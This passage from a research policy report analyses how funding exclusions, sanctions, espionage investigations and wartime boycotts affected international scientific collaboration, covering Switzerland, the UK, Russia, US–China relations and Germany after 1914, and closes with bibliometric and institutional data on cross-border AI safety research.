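| UK coordinators' caution after the 2016 vote | about 2019 | about four years | about six years |
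| UK and Swiss exclusion from the 2021 calls | 2024 or later | none | one year at most |

These studies therefore cannot show how the exclusions of the 2020s affected joint papers, but they do provide some evidence about earlier years. The UK's loss of places in Horizon 2020 bids had time to affect papers, and it had at most a small effect on the UK's links with the EU-14.

The UK left the EU on 31 January 2020, weeks before the pandemic closed laboratories across Europe. The further fall in the EU's share that Oldac dates to the UK's departure began that year, so the effects of the two events cannot be separated using British data alone. However, the intensity of co-authorship among the EU-14 countries kept rising despite the pandemic, so the pandemic alone is unlikely to explain the later slowdown with the UK, although travel to and from the UK may have recovered more slowly than travel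 within the EU.

After 2021, Swiss teams lost about a sixth of the places they could have expected in joint projects. If joint papers fall in proportion, Switzerland would lose about 7% of them in science and engineering and 2% in medicine, even under the assumption that gives the programme the most weight. A national average would hide most of this difference between fields. Fields where the EU closed calls outright, such as quantum technology, could lose much more, and any such loss will first appear in papers from 2025 onwards.

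## Deeper political breaks: Russia since 2022, the United States and China since 2018, Germany after 1914

The Swiss and British disputes were between friendly governments. Switzerland and Britain funded their researchers when the EU would not, and a Swiss physicist who wrote a paper with a German colleague ran no personal risk. War and espionage investigations have cut scientific ties more harshly. These cases help separate the effect of losing funding from the effects of losing travel, access to journals and the freedom to choose collaborators without fear.

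### Russia and the sanctions of 2014

Russia's break with European science came in two stages. After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the EU imposed travel bans, asset freezes, financial restrictions and limits on exporting "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Russia banned many EU foods in return. Neither side restricted joint research directly, but *Geo-political conflicts, economic sanctions and international knowledge flows* (Makkonen and Mitze, 2021) gives three reasons to expect harm to collaboration. Researchers had fewer chances to travel, the export rules covered much of the electronics that laboratories use, and Russian teams took part in Horizon 2020 much less than in FP7. Part of that drop came from new funding rules, under which Russian teams no longer received EU money automatically. But the Commission also reported that some scientists thought Russian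 partners would be unwelcome, just as coordinators later thought British partners would be.

Makkonen and Mitze analysed joint papers from 1995 to 2018. For each pair of countries, they divided the number of joint papers by the average of the two countries' total output. They then fitted a gravity model, which uses two countries' size, wealth and distance apart to predict how much they exchange, and compared EU–Russian pairs with other pairs before and after the sanctions began. The other pairs were either within the EU or linked the EU or Russia with Brazil, China, India and South Africa, which imposed no sanctions.

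Compared with all these pairs, EU–Russian co-authorship fell by 56–70%. When Makkonen and Mitze left out the pairs within the EU, the fall was about 15%. The smaller figure is more credible, because European integration was raising the number of joint papers within the EU anyway. The published version, *Geopolitical conflicts, sanctions and international knowledge flows* (Makkonen and Mitze, 2023), treats 15% as a lower bound. The gap widened over time and was larger in fields with military uses. Across all fields, however, EU–Russian links had started to fall behind in the late 2000s, so the sanctions probably sped up an existing decline.

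Hladchenko seems to contradict this. In her Scopus study, collaboration intensity between the EU and Russia rose after 2014 and fell only after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

| Collaboration intensity with Russia | 2013 | 2021 | 2024 | Change 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU-14 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.63 | −26% |
| EU-13 | 1.59 | 2.03 | 1.29 | −36% |
| EU candidate countries | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.08 | −11% |

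The two results are compatible because intensity was rising with almost every partner. Between 2013 and 2021 the EU-14's intensity with Russia grew by 21%, while their intensity with each of the seven other partners in her model grew by 32% to 50%. Russia therefore fell 8% to 19% behind the others, a range that includes Makkonen and Mitze's lower estimate. The EU-13's intensity with Russia grew by 28%, faster than with the UK but more slowly than with five of their seven other partners.

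### The break of 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Commission suspended Russian public bodies from Horizon 2020 and Horizon Europe, ended their part in current grants and stopped paying them. *The influence of geopolitics on research activity and international collaboration in science* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the German government suspended all official scientific cooperation with Russia and that the US government began to wind down its own. It also reports that DESY, a publicly funded German physics centre, stopped visits, conferences and joint publications with institutes in Russia and Belarus.

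Most governments still let individual scientists work with Russian colleagues. Journal editors largely refused a request from Ukrainian scientists to reject papers from Russia. *Navigating the ‘grey zone’* (Nielsen and Kaisto, 2024) reports that academies, research institutes and publishers also made their own policies, so what researchers could do depended partly on their employer. General restrictions on visas, flights and payments made travel harder for Russian scientists. Science|Business' *Publication data sees Russian science increasingly isolated* also mentions high-profile prosecutions inside Russia.

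The decline after 2022 was large, at a quarter or a third in three years, although Hladchenko calls it marginal, partly because the EU-14 still collaborated more intensively with Russia than with the US in 2024. Over the same years, the EU-14's collaboration intensity with the UK rose slightly, even though the UK was outside Horizon Europe for most of that time. The Russian figures are uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the EU-14 in 2024 runs from 0.29 to 0.97.

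Joint papers probably fell more than the intensity, because Russian output was shrinking everywhere and the intensity measure adjusts for that. If Russia's share of papers without an EU author fell by 20% and the intensity fell by 26%, the share of EU papers with a Russian author would have fallen by about 41%.

Zhang and colleagues found that the number of Russian papers in Web of Science dropped sharply after years of growth. In their monthly counts from January 2022, the proportion of Russian papers with a foreign co-author stayed fairly stable. They conclude that causes inside Russia explain the decline better than foreign researchers refusing to collaborate. One such cause is a change in incentives. An earlier government programme had pushed universities to climb the world rankings, which raised their output of international papers. Its successor, launched in 2021, stopped using the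 rankings as a measure and gave no credit for conference papers.

This conclusion is too reassuring. If the total number of papers collapses while the proportion of joint papers stays stable, the number of joint papers collapses too. Many papers published in 2022 and early 2023 must also have come from work begun before the invasion, so they are weak evidence of whether scientists abroad were starting new projects with Russians. Zhang and colleagues did find that the proportion fell in one field, particle physics, where large multinational laboratories depend on agreements between states. Russia's collaboration in this field dropped even with China and India, perhaps because a single experiment can have authors from all these countries.

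In her work on disciplines, Hladchenko found that papers written with researchers from Russia and at least one other foreign country became rarer in physics and astronomy after 2021 but slightly more common in medicine. In 2024, between 2.2% and 4.2% of the multi-country medical papers from nine EU countries had a Russian author.

In Hladchenko's comparison of databases, the intensity of multi-country papers with Russia fell between 2013 and 2024, but it stayed above the level expected by chance for the EU-14 and at about 2.5 times that level for the EU-13. She suggests that Russian scientists may have stayed in international projects without EU money. Publication lag is another explanation, since a team that lost its grant in 2022 could easily have had papers coming out two years later. For two-country papers between the EU-13 and Russia, intensity rose in OpenAlex but fell slightly in Scopus.

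### Where Russian scientists turned

Ding (2026), in *Frontlines and faultlines*, used OpenAlex to follow scientists who published from Russia before 2014 and listed only Russian addresses afterwards. The table breaks down their foreign collaborations by region.

| Share of foreign collaborations of scientists who stayed in Russia | 2013 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Western and Northern Europe | 40.7% | 30.0% |
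| East and South-East Asia, mainly China | 5.5% | 12.6% |
| West and Central Asia | 2.4% | 6.6% |

The share of Western and Northern Europe had already dropped to 35.0% by 2021. Before the invasion it fell by about 0.7 percentage points a year, and in the two years after by 2.5 points a year. The Russian government encouraged the turn eastwards by funding work with partners such as China. The national shift may be larger, because the sample leaves out scientists who began to publish after 2014, who probably had fewer contacts in the West to begin with.

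Departures also rose abruptly in 2022. In 2023 the scientists who had left Russia did 36% of their foreign collaboration with Western and Northern Europe, a larger share than those who had stayed. In most host countries, though, they became less likely to be first author or last author, who is usually the head of the team. Ding suggests that hosts offered Russians little targeted support and that sanctions made institutions wary of them.

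Isolation may also change what a country's scientists work on. Orlova (2026), who runs T-invariant, a media platform for Russian academics at home and abroad, argues that sanctions and broken academic ties have helped to turn universities and research centres into resources for the military. If so, a boycott that weakens Russian civilian science could strengthen the state's control over the research that remains. The argument is hard to test because the war would have pushed research towards military work anyway.

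### The United States and China: investigations without a ban

The US government investigated some of its scientists who had ties to China, but it did not forbid scientists to publish with Chinese colleagues. On 20 August 2018 Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, wrote to universities calling for inquiries into foreign influence and undisclosed foreign money. In November the Department of Justice launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that it ended in early 2022. According to *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025), only a small share of the initiative's cases included charges of economic espionage. Many involved researchers who had held federal grants without declaring all their Chinese posts and income.

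By July 2021, the disclosed NIH cases involved 214 scientists at 93 or more institutions, and 90% of the cases concerned resources or activities in China. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) report in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* that some scientists lost their funding or jobs and a few faced criminal investigation.

Jia and colleagues studied American scientists, and Aghion and colleagues studied Chinese ones. Both teams used data from before and after 2018 to compare scientists who had worked with partners in the other country to similar scientists whose foreign partners were elsewhere.

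| | Jia and colleagues | Aghion and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group exposed to the tensions | 35,140 US life scientists who had published with colleagues in China | 23,662 scientists in China who relied heavily on US co-authors |
| Comparison group | 78,086 US life scientists whose foreign co-authors were all elsewhere | 17,858 scientists in China who relied heavily on European co-authors |
| Years compared | 2015–2021 | 2013–2021 |
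| Effect on number of papers | −2.1% | small fall |
| Effect on citations | −10.1% | −6% |

In both countries scientists wrote almost as many papers as before, but other scientists cited their papers less. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, especially for recent papers, but Aghion and colleagues also found about 9% fewer papers in top journals.

The pandemic is the main alternative explanation for the decline, because China closed its borders in 2020. However, Jia and colleagues found that the decline began in 2019. Aghion and colleagues compared two groups that both worked in China, so both faced its travel restrictions. Zhang and colleagues report that collaboration intensity between the US and China has fallen since 2016, while intensity between the UK and China has risen. The pandemic cannot explain this contrast, but a decline since 2016 suggests that the investigations were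 not the only cause either.

### Lost funding and fear

The direct effect of the investigations can explain only part of the fall. If all 214 investigated scientists had been average members of Jia and colleagues' exposed group and had stopped publishing, this would account for less than half of the fall in papers and about a quarter of the fall in citations, measured on their logarithmic scale. The disclosed cases may be incomplete, but the assumption that every investigated scientist stopped publishing is extreme. Most of the loss must therefore have come from scientists who were never publicly named in a case.

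Interviews with 12 scientists point to three reasons. Some had less NIH money, and some had lost access to students and collaborators from China. Several had become unwilling to start projects with Chinese institutions, and moving to a new topic took them time. In a 2021 survey of 1,949 researchers at leading US universities, cited by Aghion and colleagues, 16% of those who had recently done research involving China had ended or suspended a collaboration early. The most common reason, which 61% gave, was to distance themselves from Chinese collaborators because of the China Initiative.

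The effects of fear and lost funding are hard to separate, because frightened scientists may stop applying for grants. ABC17 News reported that in a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, many had considered leaving the country or no longer applying for federal grants. Citations to NIH-funded papers fell by roughly 18% more among scientists with Chinese partners than among others, twice the difference for all papers. Some of these scientists may have lost NIH grants and others may have stopped applying, but publication records look the same in both cases.

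Scientists of Asian descent lost more than others with similar Chinese ties, which is consistent with a fear of being singled out. Monica Bertagnolli, who became NIH director in 2023, later acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers and promised to work with universities to repair relations, according to *Pandora's Box*, a commentary on politics in health research.

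### Old partners and new ones

The investigations mainly led to fewer new partnerships. Aghion and colleagues found that Chinese scientists' yearly chance of publishing with a new or recent US co-author fell by 1.8 percentage points, or 7%. Their chance of publishing with a US co-author of more than five years rose by 1.5 points. They may have kept working with Americans they already knew because new partners were harder to find.

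The Chinese scientists also replaced the missing Americans with co-authors from other countries, and their total number of new partners did not fall. But the replacements had weaker citation records on average. The loss of top-journal papers was about four times as large as the Americans' share of the author lists would imply, so many of the papers written with Americans would probably not have reached a top journal without them. The loss was greatest for the most productive Chinese scientists and in fields where US research dominates.

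Estimates for China as a whole are much less certain. Aghion and colleagues roughly calculate that there would have been 72,000 Chinese papers in top journals in 2021 without the China Initiative, instead of the 60,000 actually published. They attribute the whole observed fall in joint papers after 2018 to the policy, including any part caused by the pandemic, so their figure is probably too high. A 2024 study by Li and Wang with a similar design found a considerably smaller effect on the scientists themselves. For papers of all kinds, Aghion and colleagues estimate a loss of only 4%, and Chinese output kept growing quickly.

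Neither team could test whether collaboration recovered after the Department of Justice ended the China Initiative, because both datasets end in 2021. There is little reason to expect a quick recovery. Jia and colleagues warn that when scientists don't start projects, the drop in papers takes years to appear. Simon and Wagner (2025), writing for the Quincy Institute, an American foreign policy think tank, still see both governments treating scientific exchange as a potential security threat. The EU has also become more restrictive, and at the end of 2025 it announced that it would exclude Chinese universities from about half of Horizon Europe.

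### Germany after 1914

The First World War cut scientific ties more completely. The two sides largely stopped exchanging journals. In October 1914, 93 German scholars, scientists and artists signed a manifesto denying that the German army had committed crimes in Belgium, and many scientists in Allied countries never forgave them. In 1919 the Allied academies founded the International Research Council, which excluded Germany and its wartime allies, as did many international congresses. Mathematicians held their congresses of 1920 and 1924 without Germans.

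Few scientists wrote papers with colleagues abroad around 1914, so citations are a better measure of the break than joint papers. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, found that after 1914 scientists cited recent research from abroad less often. The titles of papers from different countries also became less alike, which suggests that scientists were moving towards different questions.

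The economists then compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad before the war with those who had relied on leading research from their own country. After 1914 the first group published fewer papers in top journals, produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms, including terms that later appeared in patents. The loss was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the most cited 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. The war cut off scientists on both sides, so the damage extended beyond Germany.

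The boycott lasted until 1926, nearly eight years after the war, when the Council lifted its ban and invited the Germans to join. The German academies declined, but German mathematicians returned to their international congress in 1928. Scientists could read one another's journals again well before then, although inflation made foreign subscriptions very expensive for German libraries. Citations may therefore have begun to recover before formal relations did.

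### Rules, money and personal risk

The table compares what scientists lost in each case.

| | Money | Travel and meetings | Publishing | Permission to collaborate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland and the UK | Most EU money from closed or restricted calls, replaced by their governments | Largely open, but the UK ended free movement | Open | Free, outside closed calls |
| Russia since 2022 | EU grants to public bodies | Harder because of limits on visas, flights and payments | Most journals still open | Usually free for individuals, but many institutions cut formal ties |
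| US and China since 2018 | Grants for joint projects harder to get | Fewer Chinese doctoral students in the US | Open | Free, but with a risk of investigation over undeclared ties |
| Germany, 1914–1926 | Little joint funding existed | No access to many congresses | Foreign journals cut off in wartime | Allied academies refused formal ties |

In most of these cases, scientists avoided more partners than the rules required. Coordinators dropped British teams that still had full rights, some scientists assumed that Russians were unwelcome in Horizon 2020, and American scientists who were not under investigation gave up projects with Chinese partners. Partners who already knew each other well coped best, including Swiss teams with old EU contacts and Chinese scientists with long-standing American co-authors.

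A coordinator who took on a British partner risked a lower score or some unpaid work, whereas an American scientist who made a mistake on a disclosure form could lose a grant or a job. It is much harder for a government to remove this second fear with money, particularly when the funder is also the investigator. The Swiss and British guarantees made clear who would pay, but a similar guarantee from the NIH would have left scientists unsure whether it was safe to have a Chinese co-author.

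The Swiss and British governments used replacement funding to keep their researchers in European projects until they could rejoin the EU programmes. The Russian government used its funding to build ties with other countries instead, so Russian scientists may have less reason to return to Western partners if the sanctions end. An excluded country may refuse to return when invited, as the German academies did in 1926.

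## How fast collaboration fell and recovered, compared across the cases

British teams lost places in EU bids for seven years, while British and EU scientists kept publishing together. After 2014, Swiss teams lost a third of their places in new projects and regained half of that loss within a year. The table compares the speed of each fall and recovery where counts exist.

Nobody counts invitations for a whole country, so the table uses places in bids or joint projects instead. The British shares come from UK government statistics and are dated by the year of the call. The Swiss project figures for 2014–2016 are dated by the year projects started and exclude 2014, because few projects start in the first year of any programme. An empty cell means there are no data.

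| Case and measure | First measurable fall | Low point | Size of fall | Half regained | All regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland 2014–2016: leadership, including individual grants | 2015 | 2015 | 68% | 2016 | 2017 |
| Switzerland 2014–2016: places in funded projects | 2015 | 2015 | 34% | 2016 | probably 2018–2021 |
| Switzerland 2014–2016: papers with the EU-14 | | | no lasting fall | | |
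| UK since 2016: places in bids | 2017 | 2023 | 59% | not by 2024 | not by 2024 |
| UK since 2016: Pillar II coordinators | 2016 | 2020, then none allowed | 78%, then 100% | not by 2024 | not by 2024 |
| UK since 2016: places in funded projects | 2015 | 2023 | 60% | not by 2024 | not by 2024 |
| UK since 2016: researchers of EU origin leaving | 2017 | | chance of leaving up 86% | | |
| UK since 2016: papers with the EU-14 | 2022 (slower growth) | | about 7% below trend in 2024 | | |
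| Switzerland 2021–2024: invitations to EPFL | 2022 | | 20% | | |
| Switzerland 2021–2024: places in joint projects | 2021 | | about 16% below expected | | |
| Switzerland 2021–2024: coordinators of consortia | 2021 | 2021–2024 | 100% | | |
| Switzerland 2021–2024: ERC grants | 2021 | 2021–2023 | nearly 100% | 2025 | probably 2025 |
| Switzerland 2021–2024: ERC winners leaving | 2022 | | 4 of 66 left | | |
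| Russia since 2022: papers with the EU-14 | 2022 | | 26% by 2024 | not by 2024 | not by 2024 |
| US and China since 2018: new US co-authors of scientists in China | after 2018 | | 7% | | |

The UK's share of places in funded projects peaked in 2014, and its share of Pillar II coordinators peaked in 2015. Both were falling before the Brexit vote could affect them, so part of the decline must have other causes, such as the growing number of bids from Spain and Italy.

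Swiss participation began to recover before Switzerland regained full access. About half of the participations missing in 2015 came back in 2016. The date of full recovery is an estimate. Subtracting the earlier years from the Swiss total for Horizon 2020 leaves roughly 800 participations a year for projects that started after 2017. That is slightly more than in 2013, although the Swiss share of the larger programme was probably still lower.

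The best guide to the speed of the UK's recovery is how much of its loss it regained in 2024, the first year of association. Its share of all funding had fallen by 10.2 percentage points and rose by 3.5, regaining about a third of the loss. By the same calculation, universities regained 30% of their loss and firms 9%. These figures are approximate because of the change in how the government measures funding. The change does not affect places in bids, where the UK regained 23% of its loss.

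Pillars I and II regained similar parts of their losses, 32% and 26% respectively. The government writes that Pillar I recovered fastest, and it did gain the most percentage points, but it had also lost slightly more points than Pillar II. Pillar I looks much closer to its earlier level mainly because it fell by about half, whereas Pillar II fell by nearly three quarters.

If British teams closed a quarter of the remaining gap every year, they would regain half of what they lost after about two and a half years and nine tenths after eight. They may recover more slowly, because the European Commission's assessment in December 2025 was much the same as the British government's for 2024. People interviewed for DSIT's evaluation expected the recovery to take considerable time, saying that consortia can take up to two years to coordinate and projects can last up to seven.

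### Half-lives and why they are rough

A quantity decays at a constant rate if it loses the same fraction of what is left every year. A university with 100 joint projects that loses 10% a year has 90 after one year, 81 after two and about 73 after three. The half-life is the time it takes to fall to half, and it is the same whether the university starts with 100 projects or with 10. For two counts taken t years apart,

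half-life = t × ln 2 ÷ ln(first count ÷ last count),

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693.

The number of projects with a British participant fell by 35% between 2016 and 2020, which is a half-life of about 6.4 years (4 × ln 2 ÷ ln(100 ÷ 65)). The number of British-led projects fell by 47.4%, a half-life of about 4.3 years. Half-lives calculated from other measures of the same decline are very different.

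| British measure | Years | Fall | Half-life in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects with a British participant | 2016–2020 | 35% | 6.4 |
| British-led projects, including individual grants | 2016–2020 | 47.4% | 4.3 |
| Share of Pillar II coordinators | 2015–2020 | 78% | 2.3 |
| Money requested in bids | 2014–2020 | 34% | 10.0 |
| Money requested in bids | 2016–2020 | 33% | 7.0 |
| Share of all money requested in bids | 2016–2020 | 50% | 4.0 |

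The starting year affects how fast the fall appears because grants follow the programme's cycle. British projects peaked in 2016, when Horizon 2020 was well under way, and measuring from a peak makes any fall look faster. For the money requested in bids, starting in 2014 instead of 2016 lengthens the half-life from seven years to ten.

The British share of the money requested has a shorter half-life than the amount because the total also changed. The amount measures how much British teams were bidding, and the share measures their weight among Europe's researchers.

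The fall also slowed over time. The money requested fell with a half-life of four years in the first year after the vote, and of more than nine years over the next three. Constant decay would eventually take British participation towards zero, but the fall in places in bids had almost stopped by the time of the exclusion.

The half-lives are therefore most useful for ranking how fast the measures fell. British teams lost consortium leadership much faster than they lost places in projects. When ERC and MSCA grants are counted as leadership, the rate of loss was in between.

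The formula does not fit the Swiss collapse of 2014. Switzerland's share of coordinations fell thirteenfold within eighteen months, which would mean a half-life of about five months and almost no Swiss coordinations by 2018. Instead, the Swiss share of coordinations added after July 2015 was close to its old level. Missed ERC calls and confusion over who could lead projects had caused the sudden drop, and such drops can reverse just as suddenly when the rules change again.

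Joint papers make collaboration appear to fall more slowly than it did, because papers from work already under way keep appearing. At the rate it has fallen since 2021, the EU-14's collaboration intensity with Russia has a half-life of about seven years. This is longer than the half-life for British-led projects, although the Russian break was far more severe.

### How long scientific ties last anyway

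Scientists also stop working together for other reasons, so some of the collaborations that ended during an exclusion would have ended anyway. Petersen (2015), in *Quantifying the impact of weak, strong, and super ties in scientific careers*, followed the co-authors of 473 physicists and cell biologists. Between 60% and 80% of co-authors published with the scientist in only one year. Among the rest, collaborations lasted four to six years on average, and about 1% lasted more than four times the average. The risk that a collaboration would end was highest at around the average length and fell afterwards.

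In ordinary partnerships, the number of joint papers a year decayed exponentially, and Petersen's figures imply a half-life of about three to four years. If British scientists had stopped forming new ties with EU colleagues after 2016, joint papers from ordinary ties would have more than halved by 2024. Papers between the UK and the EU-14 showed no such fall, so scientists must have kept forming new ties or relied on unusually strong old ones. Pairs with more than twelve times the usual number of joint papers still published at about a fifth of their peak rate twenty years after they began. All the scientists in the sample had published at least 46 papers, so the ties of less productive researchers may be weaker.

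*Micro-level network dynamics of scientific collaboration and impact* (2021) tested a similar time scale in a model of co-authorship. The model fitted better when the influence of past papers halved every five years than when it never faded. The researchers chose the five-year half-life in advance, so the result supports the idea that this influence fades but does not measure how fast.

*Team careers in science* (2024) analysed 205 million articles and identified 511,550 groups of scientists who had persistently published together. These groups usually needed a long time to form, so reopening a programme cannot restore them in a year or two.

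Bridges are ties between people who have few other contacts in common. The sociologist Ronald Burt studied them among bankers at a large firm and found that about nine in ten had gone a year later. A consortium creates many bridges when it brings together laboratories with no previous contact. Scientists who share a four-year grant probably keep theirs longer than bankers do, but these ties should still be the first to end when a country loses its place in the programme.

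Hoekman, Scherngell and colleagues, in *Acquisition of European research funds and its effect on international scientific collaboration*, compared pairs of regions in different countries, from a set of 254 regions in 25 countries, using projects and papers from 2000 to 2007. Joint EU-funded projects were followed by more joint papers. The effect was strongest for pairs that had not published together in the previous three years, which made up almost half of all pairs. It was about half as large for pairs with an average record of joint papers, and zero or sometimes negative for pairs that already published together often. The researchers suggest that EU money replaces other funding in these last pairs.

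This helps to explain why British and Swiss co-authorship held up. London and Paris are hubs in the network, so their scientists probably lost few joint papers when EU projects became scarcer. Regions with weaker links had more to lose. Hladchenko's results fit this, since two-country links with the UK declined more for the newer EU members than for the EU-14.

Hoekman and colleagues also found that regions that had taken part together in one framework programme were much more likely to do so in the next, especially in related subjects. Once the researchers accounted for this, joint papers had little or no effect. Participation in the previous programme seems to be what matters, so British teams cannot count on their many papers with EU colleagues to get them back into consortia.

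The gain from a joint project may also come late. In *Funding incentives, collaborative dynamics and scientific productivity*, Defazio, Lockett and Wright (2009) studied 294 researchers in EU-funded networks and found that collaborations formed to win funding did not make researchers more productive in the short run. But these collaborations may lead to effective ones later. If so, the UK and Switzerland could lose papers long after the missing grants would have ended.

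### Money, leadership, uncertainty or mobility

Four explanations for the falls are plausible: researchers lost money, lost the right to lead, did not know what the rules would be, or found it harder to move. The table shows which of these conditions applied in each period.

| Period | EU money | Right to lead consortia | Rules for the next few years | Free movement | Places in bids or projects |
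|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, early 2014 | Replacement promised in June | Unclear | Unclear | Kept, under threat | Share of funded places 44% lower by July 2015 |
| Switzerland, late 2014–2016 | Replaced outside Pillar I | Lost outside Pillar I | Mostly clear | Kept, under threat | Half of the loss regained |
| UK, 2016–2020 | Kept | Kept | Unclear | Kept, due to end | Share of bids halved |
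| UK, 2021–2023 | Replaced in stages | Lost in Pillar II | Unclear | Ended | Share of bids about a tenth lower |
| Switzerland, 2021–2024 | Replaced | Lost | Clear, but no date for return | Kept | About a sixth fewer than expected |

Loss of funding cannot explain the largest fall, because British teams could still win EU grants while their share of bids halved. It may matter more when no government replaces the money. The Swiss and British governments both stepped in, so their cases offer no evidence on this, except perhaps Switzerland in early 2014, when the rules were also unclear. Russian public bodies lost their EU funding, but too much else changed at the same time to isolate the effect of that loss.

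Losing the right to lead is also a weak explanation for the British decline, because more than three quarters of the fall in the UK's share of Pillar II coordinators happened while the rules still allowed British coordinators. In 2016, Swiss participations recovered half of their loss while the ban outside Pillar I still applied, although some of that recovery came from the reopened ERC and MSCA.

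In the 2020s, both countries lost the right to lead projects while their governments replaced the money. The UK lost about a tenth of its places and Switzerland about a sixth. These losses were measured differently, and the UK had already lost its most cautious partners. Still, the figures suggest that a ban on leading, with the money replaced, reduces a country's places far less than the earlier uncertainty reduced the UK's. The figures may also reflect closed calls or doubts about the replacement money, so they don't isolate the effect of the ban.

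Uncertainty is the best-supported explanation for the fall in collaboration. The clearest case is the UK between 2016 and 2020, when its teams had lost no rights in the programme and no EU money. Consistent with this, Cavallaro and Lepori found that uncertainty in the UK did more harm than the restrictions on Switzerland. In the US and China, scientists who were never publicly named in an investigation also gave up projects.

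But the Brexit vote also weakened universities' support for EU bids, and may have made the UK less attractive to partners for reasons unrelated to the programme. Uncertainty about current British rights also doesn't explain the slow return, because those rights have been clear until 2027 since the end of 2023, yet most of the loss remained in 2024. Besides short notice and doubts about the next programme, a likely cause is that coordinators who replaced a British team in 2018 have kept working with the replacement.

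The effect on mobility is harder to judge. Researchers of EU origin became more likely to leave the UK after the vote, when free movement still applied but people knew it might end. The UK's share of MSCA funding, which pays people to move, fell by 56% from its peak, while its share of ERC funding fell by 45%. We would expect a larger fall in MSCA funding if worries about moving mattered, but the difference is modest.

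The recovery weakens the case that lost mobility was the main cause. Free movement has not returned, yet in 2024 the UK regained about a third of its loss in MSCA funding and less than a quarter of its loss in ERC funding. It also applied for more MSCA postdoctoral fellowships that year than any other country, according to Science|Business' *British, Swiss and Canadian universities urge Brussels to give their countries*. Visa costs may have deterred some young researchers, as Cavallaro had warned they might, but access to the grants seems to have mattered more.

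Switzerland's return could help to separate the effect of losing the right to lead consortia from the effect of losing partners. Swiss teams could not lead consortia for four years, but they kept most of their places as ordinary partners. If they are again leading about 40 consortia a year by the 2026 calls, while British teams are still far below their old share, lost contacts will explain the slow British recovery better than the ban on leading.

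## AI safety research across borders: existing links, threats and protection

Researchers in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems, have no framework programme of their own. They collaborate through joint papers, a network of government institutes, an international grant fund, a recurring review of the evidence and a few dialogues between American and Chinese scientists. Since 2025 the American and British governments have changed the purpose of their institutes, and the EU has decided to close about half of Horizon Europe's calls to Chinese universities. The Swiss and British experience suggests ways to protect these links, but some of its lessons don't apply well to AI safety.

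### Who publishes with whom

The best counts of AI safety papers by country come from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University in Washington. Its analysts trained a machine-learning model to pick them out from hundreds of millions of papers. The observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* uses a very broad definition that includes AI security, and presents its results as estimates. By this definition, AI safety made up about 2% of AI research between 2018 and 2023.

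The table uses newer figures from the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*, which cover articles in English. An article with authors in two countries counts once for each. "Highly cited" articles are the most-cited 10% of each year's articles.

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Growth, 2019–2024 | Highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 1,643 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 916 |
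| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 264 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 313 |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 100 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 209 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 230 |

China has nearly caught up with the US in articles per year. If both countries' output grew at a steady rate, these totals imply about 2,500 American and 2,100 Chinese articles in 2024. The real gap may be smaller, because the count leaves out articles published only in Chinese.

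The American share of all articles was 30% in the older figures, which cover 2018 to 2023, and 21% in the newer ones, which cover 2019 to 2024. Replacing 2018 with 2024 cannot explain this difference. The older share implies about 13,500 American articles, which is more than the newer count, even though output was higher in the newer period. The collection or the method must have changed, so the two shares are not evidence of an American decline.

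None of these figures separates joint papers from national ones. The closest thing to such a count covers only the US. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) found that China overtook the UK in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and still held that place in 2022, the last year with complete data. But most American AI safety papers had no foreign co-author.

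According to its *Documentation*, the Emerging Technology Observatory's data on cross-border research leave out a pair of countries in any year when they wrote fewer than 25 papers together. In AI safety, this threshold would hide many links, especially between smaller countries. The UK published about 410 articles a year, so 25 with one partner would be 6% of its output. Switzerland, which is outside the top ten, published fewer than 155 a year and would have to write at least 16% of them with a single country for that link to appear.

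*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) compares links between countries across all AI research with those in randomly generated networks. From 2017 to 2021 the US had significant links with 46 countries and China with 17, mostly its neighbours and allies. The EU's members, then including the UK, had only loose links with one another. If AI safety follows the same pattern, European safety researchers depend more on their American contacts than on EU consortia.

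### Ten governments and a new name

Several governments run institutes that test advanced AI models and study their risks. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China is not a member. Its self-described counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, dates from February 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank.

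By mid-2025 both the UK and the US had taken the word "safety" out of their institutes' names. At a meeting in Canada, the network's members discussed doing the same, but some objected (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). They agreed to keep working together although their governments' policies were diverging. In December 2025 the network did change its name, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK took over as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

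The narrower subject may have helped to keep the US in the network, because a government that mainly wants to promote its AI industry also needs reliable tests. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the topics the guidance covers: choosing goals and benchmarks, making results comparable, getting a model to show its full abilities, and keeping proper logs. The guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test AI models. It builds on earlier guidance from the American standards agency NIST, so the other members still use American work.

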